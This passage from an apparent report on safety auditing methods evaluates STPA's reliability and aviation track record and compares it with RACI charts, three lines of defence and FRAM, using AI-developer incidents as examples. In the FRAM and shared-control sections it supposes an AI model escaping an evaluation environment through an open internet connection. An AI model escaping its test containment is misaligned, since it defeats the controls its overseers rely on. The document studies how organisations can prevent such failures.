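The researchers scored the results with signal detection theory, which counts mistakes of both kinds. Suppose there are 100 possible risks, and experts consider 20 of them real. An analyst also picks 20, of which 10 are on the experts' list. That gives 10 hits, 10 false alarms, 10 misses and 70 correct rejections. The analyst and the experts agree about 80 risks out of 100, which sounds good, but most of the agreement is about risks that neither picked. A standard correlation for such counts allows for this:

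r = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √(risks the analyst picked × risks the experts picked × risks the analyst rejected × risks the experts rejected)

Here r = (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80), or about 0.38. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

The best evidence on whether different analysts agree comes from CAST, a method that uses STAMP to explain past accidents. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 safety practitioners analysed a crash in Arizona that killed a pedestrian and involved an automated Uber test car. They repeated the analysis four weeks later, and the researchers compared ten of them with one another. The ten agreed significantly more when using CAST than when using two rival methods, AcciMap and AcciNet, but the correlations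 for all three methods were weak to moderate.

The participants had a much easier task than an auditor does. The researchers gave them a control structure and a list of 17 contributory factors to classify. An auditor has to decide what the requirements are and who the controllers are, so there is more to disagree about. But the participants had only an hour for each analysis and could not discuss it with anyone, so a team with several weeks might do better.

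Analysts may agree least at the level that matters most for an organisational audit. The 2023 paper cites a study in which three teams used AcciMap to analyse a healthcare case. The teams agreed more about the people and processes closest to the physical work than about the organisation above them, and they drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. The paper also cites a study of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, in which analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65 per cent when they used CAST and 38 per cent when they used AcciMap. This is encouraging for STAMP, but it rests on four analyses of one disaster.

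Analysts can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' use of CAST and the two rival methods with an expert analysis and judged the validity of all three unsatisfactory.

Combining several people's analyses may help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied one of the methods that Hulme and colleagues had compared with STPA. Individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the individuals' results. Experts also thought that some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. The 2023 paper warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. That may be acceptable in a responsibility audit, because a false alarm can usually be resolved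 by talking to the person thought not to own the responsibility, while a missed gap can last for years.

STPA shares these weaknesses with other methods. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes a general lack of evidence on the reliability and validity of methods that study whole systems of people and technology. An organisation that rejected STPA on these grounds would still have to find an alternative with better evidence.

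### What the aviation evaluations found

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has paid for two assessments of STPA, and the earlier one was more critical. *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar, 2013) examined how a group at MIT had applied the method to new procedures for spacing aircraft in flight. The reviewers disclosed that their employer, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had a contract with that group.

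The reviewers looked at whether a reader could trace each result back to the step that produced it. In the early steps, analysts with suitable training could draw the control structure and find the unsafe control actions in a systematic and repeatable way. Turning the resulting scenarios into detailed requirements was more haphazard. One requirement specified how accurate aircraft position data must be, but the reviewers could not tell where the figures came from. Another came from existing requirements for the TCAS collision-avoidance device. The reviewers concluded that analysts with the same STPA training would not always write the same requirements.

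An organisational audit is likely to have the same weakness when it moves from findings to remedies. Two auditors might agree that nobody checks a test environment but disagree about whether the developer or the outside evaluator should do it. The finding that nobody checks it then deserves more confidence than a recommendation about who should.

Terminology caused trouble too. The FAA already used "hazard" in a different sense, and in air traffic control a "controller" is a person who directs aircraft. The MIT group had to add notes or change its terms. In a company, "controller" may suggest the head of accounting, so an auditor should probably avoid the word in interviews. The labels for unsafe control actions were also confusing; for example, one series ran from 1 to 11 but had no number 3.

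Harkleroad and colleagues nevertheless recommended STPA as an additional tool for early design, but not as a replacement for the FAA's existing process. The later *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project with experts from the FAA (about 20 people), NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, and the UN's civil aviation organisation. The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They then compared the results with problems that had later appeared in operation. Neither the experts nor the original assessors had known about those problems when they did their analyses.

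The participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. More than two-thirds gave a favourable answer to every question in the final survey, and all said that STPA added something to current practice. But these were the views of people who were available to take part, not the official positions of their agencies. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. A second look by any method may find something the first one missed, and the project does not seem to have included a comparison group that spent the same extra time using ordinary methods.

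The analysis of an engine control system provides more impressive evidence. The system had passed its safety reviews and flown for two years before analysts applied STPA to it. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysts found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. The FAA approved similar systems on other aircraft without an STPA analysis, and on two occasions both engines of an aircraft shut down unexpectedly, from causes that matched ones STPA had identified years before. This was a real prediction, published before the shutdowns, but it does not show how many of the method's other warnings would ever have come true.

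Nearly all this evidence concerns machines and their operators. Harkleroad and colleagues noted that their case had not demonstrated some of STPA's abilities, including the analysis of safety culture and management decisions. The 2024 project did not apply STPA to a complete safety management system, the arrangements an airline or other organisation uses to manage its own safety.

One study in Thomas and Van Houdt's survey of earlier work comes closer. In 2016 Karanikas and Abrini used STPA to evaluate safety management systems and compared it with existing tools, including those of five civil aviation authorities. The existing tools varied greatly in what they covered, concentrated on compliance and, unlike STPA, did not consider how the parts of a safety management system influence one another. However, the study is about coverage, which does not show whether a method's answers are correct.

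Organisations are harder to test than machines. An engineer can run an engine under the predicted conditions and see whether the software shuts it down, but nobody can rerun NASA's history with an appeals channel added. An organisation may also change its structure before the analyst has finished. A more feasible test would be for two teams to audit the same organisation separately, compare the gaps they found, and then check which of those gaps caused problems over the next few years. No published study appears to have done this with STPA.

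### Objections to the method

Safety researchers distinguish between work as imagined, which is how managers and documents describe a job, and work as done. A responsibility audit can easily describe only work as imagined. At OpenAI, for example, a document would have correctly recorded that staff were on call to respond to alerts, but it would not have shown that they would advise letting the run continue on 27 June.

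Defenders can reply that STPA does not require the analyst to rely on documents. The MIT group interviewed staff for its second NASA study, and Carlucci and colleagues looked for evidence of practice. In interviews, however, people often tell an auditor what the procedure says rather than what they do. It helps to trace one recent decision, such as a waiver or an alert, through the messages and records from the time.

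Auditors also cannot show that they have found everything. Harkleroad and colleagues noticed that the MIT analysis had not specifically covered the simple danger that new information on an air traffic display might hide something more important. STPA's developers have tried to make such omissions less likely. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios that would help analysts check for missing ones. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, which presents the same work, claims that the structure makes results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, and that it could allow mathematical proofs of how many scenarios an analysis covers.

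Such a proof would apply only to the controllers and control actions in the model. It could not show that the list of requirements was complete, and an organisational audit depends mostly on that list.

An auditor can at least estimate how much is missing by having two people work separately. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations:

total gaps ≈ (gaps A found × gaps B found) ÷ gaps both found

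Suppose A finds 12 gaps, B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 15, and together they have found 14, so perhaps one remains. If only 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have found 18. The formula assumes that the two work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. In practice both find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

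A thorough audit may find too much to act on. In the aircraft-spacing study, each of nine high-level constraints for one version of the procedure led to 30 to 60 detailed requirements, or several hundred altogether. Some were duplicates, and all had the same priority under STPA. The MIT group had the same difficulty with the 250 risks it found at NASA.

Ranking risks by probability, the usual answer, works badly for management decisions. One participant in the 2024 evaluation called it misleading to put a number on human performance. Harkleroad and colleagues point out that a single measure can prevent several dangers, which suggests a more practical approach. Pilots, for instance, repeat air traffic instructions aloud, which catches many kinds of mistake. An auditor can look for organisational measures of the same kind. A rule that no test starts without a dated network check would catch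 a wrong setting, a late change and a misunderstanding between companies, so it should come before a measure that addresses only one of them.

Another objection is that a named owner may lack the power, time or independence to do the job. This is a fair criticism of an audit that stops at the table of names. In the later steps of STPA, the auditor examines whether the owner can act and what might prevent it, which is how Couturier found that the FDA's safety office could only advise. Time is easier to overlook. If a safety officer receives 40 requests a month and each takes six hours, the job needs 240 hours a month, which is more than any one person has. An auditor can also ask the owner when they last refused a request, and what happened to them afterwards.

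The hardest objection is that the audited body may control the audit. NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked for the audit of its own future authority, and OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators would examine. Participants in the 2024 evaluation described a related problem in aviation, where a company that finds new dangers by using a better method has little reason to tell the regulator, because the news could delay approval of its aircraft. An AI developer might be equally reluctant to have it put in writing that nobody was responsible for a legal duty.

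Outsiders can avoid this by working from public documents, but they then have to record many answers as unknown. As a compromise, a board or regulator could appoint the auditor and agree the list of requirements, and the auditor could publish which people, teams and dates they were not allowed to examine. The company could still withhold information, but readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

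### RACI charts, three lines of defence and FRAM

Many organisations already use simpler tools to assign responsibilities. The most common is probably the RACI chart, which lists tasks down one side and people along the top. Each cell shows whether a person is responsible for doing the task, accountable for the result, consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. By convention, each task has exactly one accountable person.

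A RACI chart would have dealt quickly with the confusion between Anthropic and Irregular if it had included the task "check that the environment has no internet connection", because the companies would have had to agree on one accountable person. But a RACI chart usually starts with the tasks people know about, and the companies may never have thought of this one. STPA derives the task from the hazard. However, a RACI chart can cover all of an organisation's work, not just safety, so it can show that the person who signs the network check is also accountable for 30 other things, or that a routine decision requires nine people's opinions.

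The three lines of defence model focuses on independence. The first line is the managers who run an activity and own its risks. The second is the specialists who set standards and monitor those managers. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the model, with their research and product teams in the first line. He argued that it could help companies find and close gaps in their risk coverage, and help boards oversee management.

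For Anthropic's tests, the model would prompt an auditor to ask who outside the evaluation team confirms that the team checks its environments, and who tells the board if it does not. STPA may raise the same points, but only if the analyst writes a requirement about them. But a company could fill all three lines with capable people and still have nobody checking the internet connection. The lines also do not guarantee that the people doing the checking have authority. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that banks had blurred their three lines, and that the staff who brought in revenue had dominated those who were supposed to check them.

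The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of finding danger in ordinary variations in work. Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed it from the view that people constantly adjust their work to suit the circumstances, usually with good results. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes six things about each: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, the time available, and what controls it. The analyst then considers how these normally vary and how the variations might combine.

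The function "run the hacking test" can serve as an example, with details that are invented apart from the deadline. The developer wants results within 48 to 72 hours, which is normal. An engineer saves time by reusing an environment from an earlier test, which usually works. The earlier test needed internet access, so the connection is open. The engineer postpones the network check because it would take an hour and the last twenty checks found nothing. Each adjustment is reasonable, and every task may have an owner, but together the adjustments let the model out. An STPA analyst could find this combination too, though STPA does not direct attention to routine success in the same way.

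FRAM gives little guidance on who should be responsible. When Carlucci and colleagues used it on an AI developer, they had to assume which groups set the policies.

| Approach | Starts from | Finds what the others tend to miss | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses and hazards | A necessary task that nobody has thought of; a decision-maker with false or missing information | Workload; the small adjustments of daily work |
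| RACI chart | Known tasks | One person with too many duties; too many people in a decision | Tasks that are not on the list; poor feedback |
| Three lines of defence | Types of role | A check that depends on the people it checks; a board with no independent source | Specific tasks that nobody does |
| FRAM | Everyday work | Harm from several normal adjustments at once | Who has the duty and the authority |

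An organisation can combine these methods. It could use STPA to find the tasks, record the agreed owners in a RACI chart that staff will read, and use the three lines model to see whether anyone independent checks the most important tasks. FRAM takes more observation, so it would make sense to save it for a few tasks where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

### Extensions for shared control

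STPA normally examines control actions one at a time, so an analyst can easily miss harm that arises only when two controllers act together. Kip Johnson, a researcher at MIT, presented an extension for coordination in 2017. It gives the analyst nine elements to check wherever controllers depend on one another, including common goals, communication, clear authority and the ability to predict what the other will do. In the Anthropic and Irregular case, checking for common understanding would have led the analyst directly to their different beliefs about internet access.

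Andrew Kopeikin, also at MIT, later developed a way to examine combinations of control actions within a team. If each controller can either act or not act, two controllers have four combinations and ten have 1,024, so the analyst has to group combinations that have the same effect. The order of actions also matters. Suppose a security team pauses a test because a model has escaped, and a research team restarts it after what it believes was a routine repair. Pausing was right, and restarting after a routine repair would normally be harmless, so an analyst who studied each team separately could miss the danger.

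Researchers have used these extensions mainly for aircraft, including swarms of drones, and there is little evidence of how well they work on company departments. OpenAI's rule that safety, security and research staff should pause an activity they cannot explain within 30 minutes would be a good place to try them. An auditor could work through the eight combinations on paper, then page all three teams at night with an invented alert and record who pauses the test, who waits for someone else, and who tries to restart it.
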